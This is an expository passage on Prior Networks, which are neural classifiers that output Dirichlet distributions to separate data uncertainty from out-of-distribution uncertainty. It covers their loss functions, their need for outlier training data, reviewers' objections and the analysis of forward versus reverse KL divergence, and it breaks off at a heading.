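# Prior Networks and their need for out-of-distribution training data

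## Classifier probabilities, posteriors and unfamiliar inputs

A Prior Network is a neural-network classifier that outputs a distribution over class probabilities rather than a single set of them. Malinin and Gales (2018) proposed it in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* as a way to get the kind of uncertainty estimate from one network that Bayesian statistics gets from many. It is meant to distinguish inputs that are hard to label from inputs unlike anything in the training data, which an ordinary classifier doesn't distinguish. To do this, it is also trained on a second set of data made up of unfamiliar inputs, and much of the later debate about Prior Networks is about where that set should come from.

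### What a softmax output leaves out

An ordinary neural classifier ends in a layer that computes one real number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z_1, …, z_K into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax converts logits of 3, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The probabilities are positive and sum to one for any input, and no class means "none of these". If a network trained on handwritten digits receives a photograph of a shoe, it still divides all the probability among the ten digits. The digits here are in-domain data, meaning inputs from the distribution that the classifier learned to label. The shoe is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input.

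Nothing in the arithmetic forces the classifier to give the shoe equal probabilities for every class. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU networks, a very common kind, become nearly certain of one class when inputs are far enough from the origin. A ReLU network, whose units output either zero or their positive input, divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. A straight line outward from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to distance, so the softmax probability of the leading class tends to 1. This holds in almost every direction, provided that no region has two classes with identical linear parts, which would be very unlikely in a normally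 trained network.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values lie in a fixed range. Overconfidence on images is also milder than the theorem might suggest. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) found that unfamiliar images tend to produce weaker activations in the last hidden layer, and in unusual combinations, because the later layers respond mainly to features that distinguish the training classes. Weaker activations make the softmax probabilities more even. Researchers still raise the problem, however. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) has an appendix on published warnings against reading softmax output as model confidence, and *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) is motivated by overconfidence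 on unfamiliar inputs.

An unconfident output is also hard to interpret. In *Prior and Posterior Networks*, Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021) describe two classes whose data form overlapping clusters, and a new point for which the classifier returns 50/50. The point may lie in the overlap, where both labels are common. The 50/50 output may then be exactly right, and more training examples would not change it. This is data uncertainty, which many papers call aleatoric. Or the point may lie far from both clusters, where no training example bears on the answer. This is knowledge uncertainty, often called epistemic, though Malinin and Gales treat the part that comes from a mismatch between training and test data as a separate kind, distributional uncertainty. The distinction matters when choosing which inputs to pay experts to label, because labels for the distant point will improve the classifier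 more than labels for the point in the overlap.

### The Bayesian answer and its price

A Bayesian keeps the two apart by not settling on one model. Write θ for all the parameters (weights) of a network and D for the training data. Start with a prior p(θ), a distribution over weights before any data arrive. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / ∫ p(D | θ) p(θ) dθ

Weights that fit the training labels well have higher posterior probability, and usually many quite different settings of the weights fit them about equally well. Each setting gives its own class probabilities for a new input, and the Bayesian prediction is their average, weighted by the posterior. A single softmax output doesn't show how much the class probabilities vary around that average.

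With three classes, we can draw this as a triangle whose corners are *setosa*, *versicolor* and *virginica*, the three species in a classic dataset of iris measurements. Each point in the triangle represents one set of three probabilities. A corner gives all the probability to one species, the middle of an edge splits it evenly between two, and the centre gives a third to each. Statisticians call the triangle a probability simplex; for K classes it has K corners and K − 1 dimensions. Each plausible model's prediction is a dot in the triangle. For a typical *setosa*, the dots should cluster near its corner. For a flower whose petals would suit either *versicolor* or *virginica*, they should gather on the edge between those two. When Ulmer and colleagues trained 50 networks and plotted their predictions for such a flower, most of the dots did land there. For a flower unlike any in the data,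 the dots should ideally scatter over the whole triangle, since nothing in the data forces the models to agree, but Malinin and Gales warn that with tens of millions of weights it is hard to choose a prior and an approximation that guarantee this.

Deep networks require an approximation because the integral in Bayes' rule runs over every possible setting of the weights, with one dimension per weight, and has no closed form. Averaging the predictions requires a second integral over the same space. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call the posterior intractable "for all but the simplest networks". So practitioners collect a handful of models, called an ensemble, and treat them as if they were draws from the posterior. There are two popular ways to get an ensemble.

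Of the two methods, Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation to train. Dropout sets randomly chosen units of a network to zero at each training step. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, kept dropout on at test time and ran each input through the network many times. Each pass uses a slightly different network, and they showed that, in a certain sense, the collection approximates a Bayesian posterior. In one demonstration, they rotated an image of the digit 1 in twelve steps and made 100 passes for each. Partway through the rotation, the network's label changed to 5, but the probability of 5 varied across passes over almost the whole range from 0 to 1. Training takes no more computation than for an ordinary dropout network. Prediction takes more computation with each added pass, though ten passes gave a reasonable estimate in one of their regression examples.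 The passes can run in parallel, so the waiting time need not grow.

Deep ensembles average the outputs of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, used five networks by default, which requires five times the training, storage and computation per prediction of a single network. They trained on handwritten digits and tested on images of letters. As they added networks, the ensemble's predictions on letters became uncertain much faster than those of Monte Carlo dropout, which stayed confident about some letters. The ensemble agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Gillis and Trappenberg still treat deep ensembles as the standard against which to rate other methods, with diminishing returns beyond five members. A Prior Network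 is meant to capture the spread of an ensemble's predictions in a single pass, without the extra computation.

### The Dirichlet distribution

To do without the dots one needs a formula for a density over the simplex. The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive concentration parameter α_c per class. At a point μ = (μ_1, …, μ_K) its density is

Dir(μ; α) = Γ(α0) / (Γ(α_1) × … × Γ(α_K)) × μ_1^(α_1 − 1) × … × μ_K^(α_K − 1)

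where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial, and α0 is the sum of the concentration parameters. The mean of the distribution gives class c the probability α_c/α0. The sum α0 is the precision: multiply every parameter by ten and the mean stays where it was, while the density closes in around it.

The parameters can also be read as counts. The Dirichlet with parameters (1, 1, 1) has a flat density over the triangle, so every set of class probabilities is equally likely. If we start from this prior and observe 100 labels for some fixed kind of input, all of them class one, Bayes' rule adds the counts to the parameters and the posterior is (101, 1, 1). If the 100 labels were instead divided evenly among the classes, the posterior would be about (34.3, 34.3, 34.3), allowing fractional counts. Both posteriors rest on 100 labels and differ in how those labels were divided among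 the classes, while the flat Dirichlet rests on no labels.

### Measures of uncertainty

Entropy, −Σ_c p_c ln p_c, measures how evenly probability is spread across classes. Its unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. It ranges from zero, when one class has all the probability, to ln K, when all K classes are equally probable. For three classes, the maximum is about 1.10. The entropy of an average prediction measures total uncertainty, whatever its cause.

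Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If four models all return 50/50 on a two-class problem, the average prediction and each individual prediction have an entropy of 0.69. The mutual information is zero because the predictions, though uncertain, are identical. If two models instead return 99/1 and the other two return 1/99, the average is still 50/50, with an entropy of 0.69, but each individual prediction has an entropy of only 0.06, so the mutual information is 0.64. Almost all of the uncertainty now comes from disagreement between the models, which is why mutual information is used to measure knowledge uncertainty.

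For a Dirichlet the average runs over the whole density, and both measures have closed forms:

entropy = −Σ_c (α_c/α0) ln(α_c/α0)

mutual information = −Σ_c (α_c/α0) × ( ln(α_c/α0) − ψ(α_c + 1) + ψ(α0 + 1) )

Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of ln Γ. Malinin and Gales also use differential entropy, −∫ p(μ) ln p(μ) dμ over the simplex. It measures the spread of the Dirichlet itself and is largest when the Dirichlet is flat. Unlike ordinary entropy, it can be negative, and for three classes it always is. The table gives all three measures, in nats, for the Dirichlets above.

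| Dirichlet parameters | Mean prediction | Entropy | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (101, 1, 1) | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.008 | −7.27 |
| (34.3, 34.3, 34.3) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.010 | −3.46 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.265 | −0.69 |

Entropy distinguishes the easy input, (101, 1, 1), from the other two, but it is 1.10 for both (34.3, 34.3, 34.3), a toss-up backed by strong evidence, and (1, 1, 1), total ignorance. It can't separate these two because it depends only on the mean, which they share. Mutual information is more than 25 times larger for (1, 1, 1) than for (34.3, 34.3, 34.3). Differential entropy also separates them, but it differs widely between (101, 1, 1) and (34.3, 34.3, 34.3), which rest on equal evidence, so it partly reflects data uncertainty.

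The two measures of spread can rank inputs in opposite orders. When the concentration parameters drop below 1, the density moves from the middle of the triangle towards its edges and corners. At (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), mutual information rises to 0.84, because nearly every point drawn is a confident prediction and the predictions contradict each other, while differential entropy falls to about −13. It is debatable which of the two Dirichlets better represents ignorance. Gillis and Trappenberg also report work showing that mutual information can understate knowledge uncertainty when there are many classes, and they regard the split into two kinds of uncertainty as a modelling convention that depends on the choice of model and features.

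Training a Prior Network means pushing its Dirichlet towards a target, which requires a measure of how much the two differ. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of p relative to q is the average of ln p − ln q over points drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise, and for a pair of Dirichlets it also has a closed form. It is not symmetric. If the target is the flat Dirichlet (1, 1, 1) and the network outputs (34.3, 34.3, 34.3), the forward KL divergence, of target relative to model, is 36.4 nats, because the target spreads its density over the whole triangle and the model has almost none outside the centre. The reverse KL divergence, of model relative to target, is only 2.8 nats. The two directions therefore penalise different mistakes when the fit is imperfect.

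### Scoring a detector of unfamiliar inputs

Researchers usually judge an uncertainty measure by how well it separates OOD inputs from in-domain ones. They treat OOD inputs as the positive class and flag every test input whose uncertainty is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more of the OOD inputs but also wrongly flags more in-domain ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the fraction of OOD inputs flagged against the fraction of in-domain inputs flagged as the threshold varies, and the AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random in-domain one. An AUROC of 50% is equivalent to guessing, and 100% is a perfect ranking.

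Plain softmax confidence does better on this scale than its reputation suggests. Pearce and colleagues reported scores of 75 to 99 across common image datasets and network designs, and found that modifications designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 points. The margin depends on the test, however. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) trained networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and tested them against textures and wildlife pictures. A deep ensemble clearly beat a single network in that test.

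AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A network can reach an AUROC of 100 if every OOD input scores above every in-domain one, even if its Dirichlets resemble no posterior. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that an output should be interpreted as Bayesian.

AUROC can also make a detector look better than it is when OOD inputs are rare. Suppose a test set contains 100 OOD inputs and 10,000 in-domain inputs, and that some threshold catches 90 of the OOD inputs while raising false alarms on 5 per cent of the rest. That looks excellent on the ROC curve, but 500 of the 590 flagged inputs are in-domain. The precision-recall curve shows this problem because it plots precision, the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, against recall, the share of OOD inputs caught. Random guessing gives an area under that curve (AUPR) equal to the share of OOD inputs in the test set, so AUPR figures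 from test sets with different shares are not comparable. Malinin and Gales encountered the problem with Semeion, a set of handwritten digits too small to balance against their main digit dataset, MNIST. An ordinary network scored an AUROC of 92.7 at telling the two apart, but an AUPR of 76.4.

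## How a Prior Network is built and trained

The spread of an ensemble's predictions depends on the prior, the approximation and other design choices, and nobody sets it directly. Malinin and Gales also pointed out that the posterior p(θ | D) is the same for every test input. Models drawn from it disagree about an input only if weights that fit the training data equally well happen to give different outputs for that input. Malinin and Gales therefore chose the Dirichlet distribution they wanted for each kind of input and trained one network to output it.

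### A precursor that graded spoken English

The idea came from work on grading spoken English automatically. *Incorporating Uncertainty into Deep Learning for Spoken Language Assessment* (Malinin, Ragni and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that estimates how much to trust each grade it gives, so that candidates with doubtful grades can go to a human examiner. The network took 33 measurements of a candidate's pronunciation, fluency and acoustics, and output the mean and variance of a normal distribution over grades. Ordinary training fits that variance to the spread of grades in the data, but does nothing to make it large for unusual candidates.

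Training had two stages. In the first, a network was trained in the ordinary way on 4,300 candidates. In the second, training continued from those weights on real and artificial candidates together, using a KL divergence for each group. For real candidates, the target was the first network's output. For artificial ones, the target kept the first network's grade but had a larger variance, which grew with the candidate's squared distance from the average of the training data.

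Malinin and colleagues tested the result on 224 new candidates. They replaced the network's grades with human ones, starting where the predicted variance was highest, and measured how fast agreement with the examiners improved. A random order scores 0 and the best order scores 1. The network scored 0.364, against 0.230 for the same design without artificial candidates. A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows with distance from its training data, scored 0.233. Monte Carlo dropout scored 0.040 with ReLU units but 0.226 with tanh units, which have a smooth S-shaped response. That gap supports the complaint about ensembles, since a routine design choice determined whether the models' disagreement was informative. The test was small, though, and they gave no error bars.

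A single variance can't show whether a candidate's grade is hard to settle or the candidate is unlike any in the training data. Classifiers had the same problem. Malinin (2019), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning with application to Spoken Language Assessment*, discusses a method by Kimin Lee and colleagues, who trained a classifier to give every class the same probability on outliers. The classifier then gives the same output for an unfamiliar input as for a familiar one where all the classes overlap. A Dirichlet distribution can distinguish the two cases by its precision.

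### Three shapes and three layers

Malinin and Gales wanted the network's Dirichlet to take one of three shapes on the simplex:

- a sharp peak at a corner, for a familiar input that is easy to label;
- a sharp peak at the centre, for a familiar input whose classes overlap;
- a flat density, for an unfamiliar input.

The peak at the centre is a simplification. Malinin adds that for any familiar input the peak should sit at the correct class probabilities, wherever they lie on the simplex. For unfamiliar inputs, Malinin and Gales applied the principle of insufficient reason, which treats all sets of class probabilities as equally likely when there are no grounds to prefer any of them.

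They expressed the same scheme as a formula. Write μ for a vector of class probabilities, as before, x for the input and y for its label. The prediction is then

P(y = c | x, D) = ∫∫ p(y = c | μ) p(μ | x, θ) p(θ | D) dμ dθ

The factor p(y = c | μ) equals μ_c and represents data uncertainty, since the label can still be uncertain even when μ is known exactly. The factor p(μ | x, θ) is the Dirichlet that the network outputs, and its spread represents distributional uncertainty. The factor p(θ | D) is the posterior over weights and represents model uncertainty. If the Dirichlet shrinks to a single point for every input, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bayesian average over models. The ordinary approach thus has two layers, for data and model uncertainty, and a Prior Network adds a third between them.

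In practice, however, Malinin and Gales removed the outermost layer. They replaced p(θ | D) with a point estimate, which puts all the probability on one trained setting of the weights, θ̂. The integral over θ disappears:

P(y = c | x) = ∫ p(y = c | μ) p(μ | x, θ̂) dμ = α_c/α0

Using a single set of weights reduces computation, because the remaining integral has an exact solution and only one network is needed. But as Ulmer and colleagues note, the weight posterior can then no longer supply an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. If 4,000 more training examples would have led to different weights, the output doesn't reflect that. Malinin and Gales mention that one could train several Prior Networks and compare them, which would restore this estimate but again require the computation of an ensemble.

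The name refers to the middle layer, a prior over class probabilities for an input whose label is not yet known. Malinin later wrote in a footnote that "Posterior Network" would have been a better name, since the Dirichlet stands in for the distribution that an ensemble samples after training.

### From logits to concentration parameters

Almost any classifier can serve as a Prior Network without changing its architecture. Malinin and Gales used variants of VGG, a standard image-recognition network. They took the exponential of each logit as a concentration parameter, α_c = exp(z_c). The mean of the Dirichlet, α_c/α0, is then the softmax output. An ordinary classifier can therefore be read as outputting a Dirichlet of which only the mean is used.

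Ordinary training does not determine the rest of that Dirichlet. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class y, which equals ln α0 − ln α_y in terms of the concentration parameters. Adding a constant b to every logit multiplies every concentration parameter, and hence α0, by exp(b). Both logarithms therefore change by b, and the loss stays the same. The table shows this for three sets of logits, with the first class as the correct one. The middle row uses the logits from the earlier softmax example, and the other two rows add a constant to them.

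| Logits | Concentration parameters | Mean | Cross-entropy | Precision | Average KL between two draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −2, −3 | 1, 0.14, 0.05 | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | 0.17 | 1.2 | 1.69 |
| 3, 1, 0 | 20.1, 2.7, 1 | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | 0.17 | 23.8 | 0.084 |
| 5, 3, 2 | 148.4, 20.1, 7.4 | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | 0.17 | 175.9 | 0.011 |

The last column gives the average KL divergence between two sets of class probabilities drawn independently from the Dirichlet. Malinin shows that it equals (K − 1)/α0, so for a given number of classes it depends only on the precision. It varies about 150-fold down the table, while the cross-entropy stays the same. A network trained only on cross-entropy may end up with any of these precisions, depending on its starting weights and how the optimisation proceeds.

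One can also view the network's output as a mean and a precision, with α_c equal to their product. A Prior Network then resembles a classifier with a second output that scores how familiar the input is. Malinin called such a classifier an ad hoc version of a Prior Network. It can estimate the probability that an input is in-domain, but this estimate has no defined relation to the uncertainty about any particular class. The precision of a Dirichlet is related to that uncertainty because it controls how much the class probabilities can vary around their mean. Both designs still have to learn the familiarity score from examples of unfamiliar inputs.

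### The loss and its targets

Since cross-entropy can't fix the precision, Malinin and Gales compared the whole Dirichlet with a target. Their loss adds two averages, one over in-domain data and one over the outlier training set:

L = E_in[ KL( Dir(β) ‖ Dir(α(x)) ) ] + γ E_out[ KL( Dir(1, …, 1) ‖ Dir(α(x)) ) ]

Here α(x) is the network's output for input x, β is a sharp target that depends on the label, and γ is the weight on the outliers. Both terms use the forward KL divergence, of the target relative to the model. Malinin and Gales later switched to the reverse direction in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019).

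For any target β with precision β0, the divergence is

KL = ln Γ(β0) − ln Γ(α0) + Σ_c ( ln Γ(α_c) − ln Γ(β_c) ) + Σ_c (β_c − α_c)(ψ(β_c) − ψ(β0))

so no sampling is necessary. Its derivative with respect to the logit z_c is

α_c × ( [ψ(α_c) − ψ(α0)] − [ψ(β_c) − ψ(β0)] )

The first square bracket is the average of ln μ_c under the network's Dirichlet, and the second is its average under the target. Training adjusts the logits until the two averages match for every class.

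Suppose the network outputs (34.3, 34.3, 34.3) for an outlier. The mean is already uniform, so a loss that penalized only unequal class probabilities would be at its minimum and would leave the weights unchanged. The divergence from the flat Dirichlet is still 36.4 nats, as calculated earlier, and its derivative with respect to each of the three logits is about 13.4. A step of gradient descent on the logits therefore lowers all three by the same amount, which reduces the precision without changing the mean.

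The in-domain target needs more care because a class label does not specify a precision. Malinin and Gales set the target precision by hand, at 100 or 1,000 depending on the dataset. The label does provide a mean, but a mean of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest would require concentration parameters of zero, which a Dirichlet does not allow. Parameters close to zero also make the loss hard to optimise. Malinin and Gales therefore smoothed the labels, giving each wrong class a small probability ε and the correct class 1 − (K − 1)ε.

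If ε is one divided by the target precision, every wrong class has a concentration parameter of 1. With ten classes and a target precision of 100, the correct class has a parameter of 91 and a mean probability of 0.91. At a precision of 1,000, these rise to 991 and 0.991. The flat target for outliers gives each of the ten classes a parameter of 1, for a precision of 10.

Malinin interprets the sharp target as the posterior from a flat Dirichlet prior after 90 or 990 observations of the correct class for this input. These numbers are not counts from the data. An image in these training sets usually has one label, and the target precision is the same for common and rare kinds of image.

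The 2018 settings were as follows.

| In-domain data | Target precision | Weight on cross-entropy | Outlier training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,000 | 0 | Synthetic images from factor analysis |
| SVHN (house numbers in street photographs) | 1,000 | 1 | CIFAR-10 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten kinds of object) | 100 | 1 | CIFAR-100 |

The extra term in the third column is ordinary cross-entropy on the in-domain data, which Malinin and Gales added to the loss for SVHN and CIFAR-10. It helps place the mean correctly but, for the reason given above, does not constrain the precision. Their 2019 follow-up acknowledged that the original loss needed such help to classify competitively. With the extra term, the 2018 network mislabelled 8.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images, against 8.0 per cent for an ordinary classifier. Without it, networks trained on the forward divergence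 in 2019 mislabelled 14.7 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because the 2018 network trained for 100 passes through the data and the later ones for 45, but the ordinary classifiers had an error of 8.0 per cent in both papers.

The 2018 paper gave the two KL terms equal weight (γ = 1). The earlier grader of spoken English had an adjustable weight in the same position, but Malinin and colleagues found that its value made little difference. The weight mattered more with the reverse KL divergence. On simple artificial data, Malinin had to weight the outliers ten times as heavily as the in-domain examples.

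### One training step

Putting the pieces together, a single update of the network goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of labelled in-domain examples and a batch of outliers. The outliers need no labels.
2. Run both batches through the same network and exponentiate the logits to get α(x) for every input.
3. For each in-domain example, build the target β from its label, the smoothing constant ε and the target precision. Compute the KL divergence of this target relative to Dir(α(x)).
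4. For each outlier, compute the KL divergence of Dir(1, …, 1) relative to Dir(α(x)).
5. Average the divergences within each batch. Add the in-domain average, γ times the outlier average and, if wanted, the cross-entropy on the in-domain batch.
6. Differentiate the total with respect to the weights and adjust them to reduce it.

If the two batches are the same size, each training step takes roughly twice the computation of an ordinary one. Training can take fewer or more steps than for an ordinary classifier. Malinin and Gales trained their MNIST network for 10 passes through the data, compared with 30 for the ordinary classifier, but they trained their CIFAR-10 network for 100 passes, compared with 45. They also needed less dropout than usual, because the outliers discouraged overfitting. The outlier set is not needed after training. The network processes a new input once, and the formulas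 for entropy, mutual information and differential entropy apply directly to its output.

### Where the outliers came from

The loss includes an average over out-of-distribution inputs. Malinin and Gales acknowledged that the true distribution of these inputs is unknown and that no samples from it are available, so they had to use a substitute.

Malinin explains that the training outliers should surround the in-domain data closely without overlapping it, because the network uses them to learn a boundary around that data. If the outliers all lie far away, many boundaries separate the two groups equally well, and the network may give a sharp Dirichlet to an unfamiliar input in the gap between them. If the outliers overlap with the in-domain data, the network gives some familiar inputs a flat Dirichlet. The outliers should also share the in-domain data's general structure. A classifier of natural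 photographs will mostly receive other natural photographs, so training it against cartoons or random noise would leave the boundary too loose.

For MNIST, Malinin and Gales made outliers with factor analysis, which had also supplied the artificial candidates for the English grader. Factor analysis describes each image as the average image, plus a weighted sum of fixed patterns, plus independent noise in every pixel. They fitted 50 patterns to the digits. In the model, each image's 50 weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 1. Sampling new weights from this distribution produces images that resemble the training digits, and increasing the variance tends to move the samples farther from the average image.

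In the thesis, Malinin multiplied both this variance and that of the pixel noise by three. This raises the sum of the squares of the 50 weights from about 50, give or take 10, to about 150, give or take 30. Nearly all the samples therefore land outside the region where digits lie in the model, and in every direction from it. The resulting images look quite unlike MNIST, though some contain shapes that resemble digits.

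Factor analysis can only combine patterns linearly, which is too crude for colour photographs. Malinin and Gales used existing datasets as out-of-distribution data instead of a more powerful generator, such as the generative adversarial network that Lee and colleagues had trained to produce samples at the edge of the data. For the network trained on SVHN, they used CIFAR-10, whose animals and vehicles look nothing like house numbers. For the one trained on CIFAR-10, they used CIFAR-100, which has similar small colour photographs but a hundred different categories, none of them in CIFAR-10.

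CIFAR-100 is close to ideal by Malinin's criteria, but it was luck that such a dataset already existed. It has 50,000 training images in the same format, from a similar range of subjects, with no overlap in classes. Few practical problems have a companion dataset like this. Malinin describes choosing outliers for real tasks as "highly non-trivial" and generating suitable ones as an open problem.

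### What the reviewers objected to

Reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published Malinin and Gales's paper, raised two basic objections that another experiment could not easily address and that later work has kept returning to. One reviewer also asked for harder data than MNIST, the only image dataset used in the version they read, and the published version includes CIFAR-10.

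One reviewer thought the Bayesian presentation was overdone. The paper builds a hierarchy of distributions, then adopts a point estimate, which removes the part that Bayesian inference would have to compute. The reviewer considered the result a softmax classifier trained with an extra penalty and wrote that "there is very little to do with Bayes here". The reviewer also saw the method as a fairly direct transfer of the 2017 grader from normal distributions to Dirichlets, and complained that the equal weighting of the two loss terms was unjustified.

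This is a fair description of the training. The loss never applies Bayes' rule to the weights, and the precision for an input reflects targets that the designers picked. The reviewer is right that the predicted class probabilities reduce to a softmax, but the measures of uncertainty do not, because they also depend on the precision, which softmax discards. A Prior Network can therefore be useful for telling ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones without being Bayesian in any strong sense. The further suggestion that its spread matches what a posterior would have given is harder to defend.

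Another reviewer, who liked the paper, pointed out that methods of this kind assume someone has specified the out-of-distribution samples. What counts as out-of-distribution depends on the application. For a speech recogniser, it could be another language, a word missing from the vocabulary or an unfamiliar background noise, and a detector's performance can differ greatly between them. Training a network to detect foreign speech gives it no examples of unfamiliar noise. Malinin and Gales had conceded that they lacked samples from the true distribution of out-of-distribution inputs, but the reviewer's examples suggest that there may be no single such distribution.

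## What the mathematics says about the loss on familiar inputs

The target built from a single label peaks in one corner of the simplex. For a familiar input whose classes overlap, Malinin and Gales wanted a sharp peak in the center instead. That peak has to come from a compromise between the targets of similar inputs with different labels. In their 2019 paper, they showed that the reverse KL divergence produces this peak and the forward KL divergence does not.

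### Averaging over labels

Ordinary classifiers also learn from single labels, and minimising their average loss gives probabilities that match the label frequencies. If 70 per cent of a group of near-identical images are labelled "cat" and the rest "dog", the average cross-entropy is lowest at probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A Prior Network also has a precision, which the labels don't specify, so the result of averaging depends on which loss function is used.

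Suppose that label c occurs with probability q_c for some input. The 2019 target for label c, written β^(c), has a parameter of β + 1 for class c and 1 for every other class, with β usually 100. Averaged over labels, the forward loss is

Σ_c q_c KL( Dir(β^(c)) ‖ Dir(α) )

Each divergence is the average of the log target density minus the average of the log model density, both over draws from the target. The first part doesn't depend on the network. In the second, averaging over labels as well as over draws is the same as drawing from a mixture of the targets. The loss therefore equals

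KL( Σ_c q_c Dir(β^(c)) ‖ Dir(α) ) + constant

This mixture has a peak in the corner of every class that occurs as a label, and almost no density between the peaks. The forward divergence is large wherever the target has density and the model has little, so the best single Dirichlet must cover all those corners. This requires a low precision, which moves its density out of the centre. Malinin and Gales call this "inverting" the Dirichlet.

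With the two distributions swapped, the averaged loss is

Σ_c q_c KL( Dir(α) ‖ Dir(β^(c)) ) = E[ ln Dir(μ; α) − Σ_c q_c ln Dir(μ; β^(c)) ]

where E is an average over draws μ from the model. The loss now averages the logarithms of the target densities instead of the densities themselves. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of a Dirichlet density is Σ_k (β_k − 1) ln μ_k, which is linear in the parameters. Averaging the logarithms therefore averages the parameters:

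Σ_c q_c ln Dir(μ; β^(c)) = ln Dir(μ; β̄) + constant, where β̄ = Σ_c q_c β^(c)

The reverse loss is thus KL( Dir(α) ‖ Dir(β̄) ) plus a constant, and is lowest when α = β̄. For the targets above, β̄_k = 1 + βq_k. The resulting mean is close to the label probabilities but slightly more uniform, and the precision is β + K regardless of how the labels are divided among the classes.

The problem comes from combining forward KL with single labels. Malinin and Gales stress that forward KL would be a sensible criterion if the correct Dirichlet, or samples of class probabilities from it, were available for every input.

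### A three-class example

With three equally likely labels and β = 100, the targets are (101, 1, 1), (1, 101, 1) and (1, 1, 101). Reverse KL averages them to (34.3, 34.3, 34.3), which gives the sharp central peak in the earlier table.

For forward KL, recall that training matches the average of ln μ_c under the network's Dirichlet to its average under the target. When class c is the label, the target average is ψ(101) − ψ(103) = −0.02. When it isn't, the average is ψ(1) − ψ(103) = −5.21. Over the three labels this comes to

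(−0.02 − 5.21 − 5.21) / 3 = −3.48

The average log-probability of a class is near ln(1/3) = −1.10 for a Dirichlet concentrated around the centre, and −1.5 for the flat Dirichlet. An average of −3.48 requires most draws to give the class a probability close to zero, which requires parameters below 1. Solving ψ(α) − ψ(3α) = −3.48 gives α = 0.219 for each class.

The table compares the two solutions with the targets for a clear input and an outlier. It also includes a milder case, in which 90 per cent of the labels agree and the other two classes have 5 per cent each.

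| Input | Loss | Concentration parameters | Mean prediction | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, one label | either | 101, 1, 1 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.008 | −7.27 |
| Familiar, labels 90/5/5 | reverse | 91, 6, 6 | 0.88, 0.06, 0.06 | 0.009 | −4.81 |
| Familiar, labels 90/5/5 | forward | 1.00, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.365 | −4.75 |
| Familiar, labels equal | reverse | 34.3, 34.3, 34.3 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.010 | −3.46 |
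| Familiar, labels equal | forward | 0.22, 0.22, 0.22 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.659 | −4.18 |
| Outlier | either | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.265 | −0.69 |

Under forward KL, the familiar but ambiguous input has a mutual information of 0.659, about two and a half times that of an outlier, so a detector based on mutual information would flag the ambiguous input first. Even the 90/5/5 input scores above the outlier, so modest label disagreement is enough to reverse the order. Forward KL also distorts the prediction for that input, giving the leading class 0.70 instead of 0.90. Differential entropy still ranks the outlier highest under both losses, because it falls when density moves into the corners of the simplex.

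Malinin and Gales saw the same pattern when they trained small networks on three heavily overlapping clusters of points surrounded by a thin shell of outliers. After forward training, mutual information was higher along the class boundaries than outside the data, whereas after reverse training it was low throughout the data and high outside.

### Noisy digits

The 2018 paper already showed a symptom of this fault. Malinin and Gales wanted a harder test than clean MNIST, whose classes barely overlap, so they added Gaussian noise to the training and test images. The noise had a standard deviation of 3, while the pixels range only from −1 to 1. The outliers in the test came from OMNIGLOT, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets.

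An ordinary network's AUROC, using entropy, fell from 98.8 without noise to 58.4 with it. With noise, Monte Carlo dropout scored 79.1 using mutual information, while the Prior Network scored 99.8 using differential entropy but 22.3 using mutual information. A score that far below 50 means that mutual information did separate the two groups, but in the wrong order, with the noisy digit scoring higher than the foreign character in more than three-quarters of random pairs.

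The derivation predicts this for a network trained on forward KL. Noise makes digits hard to tell apart, so similar-looking images have different labels. For ten equally likely classes and the 2018 MNIST targets, the calculation above gives a mutual information of 1.21 for the ambiguous digit and 0.37 for an outlier. The differential entropies are −38.9 and −12.8, which is the correct order. Real noisy digits are less ambiguous than this extreme case, but the 90/5/5 case suggests that they needn't be this ambiguous for the effect to appear.

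In 2018, Malinin and Gales concluded from the test that differential entropy was the better measure when classes are indistinct. The later analysis shows that this choice of measure compensated for the loss function.

### Classification error

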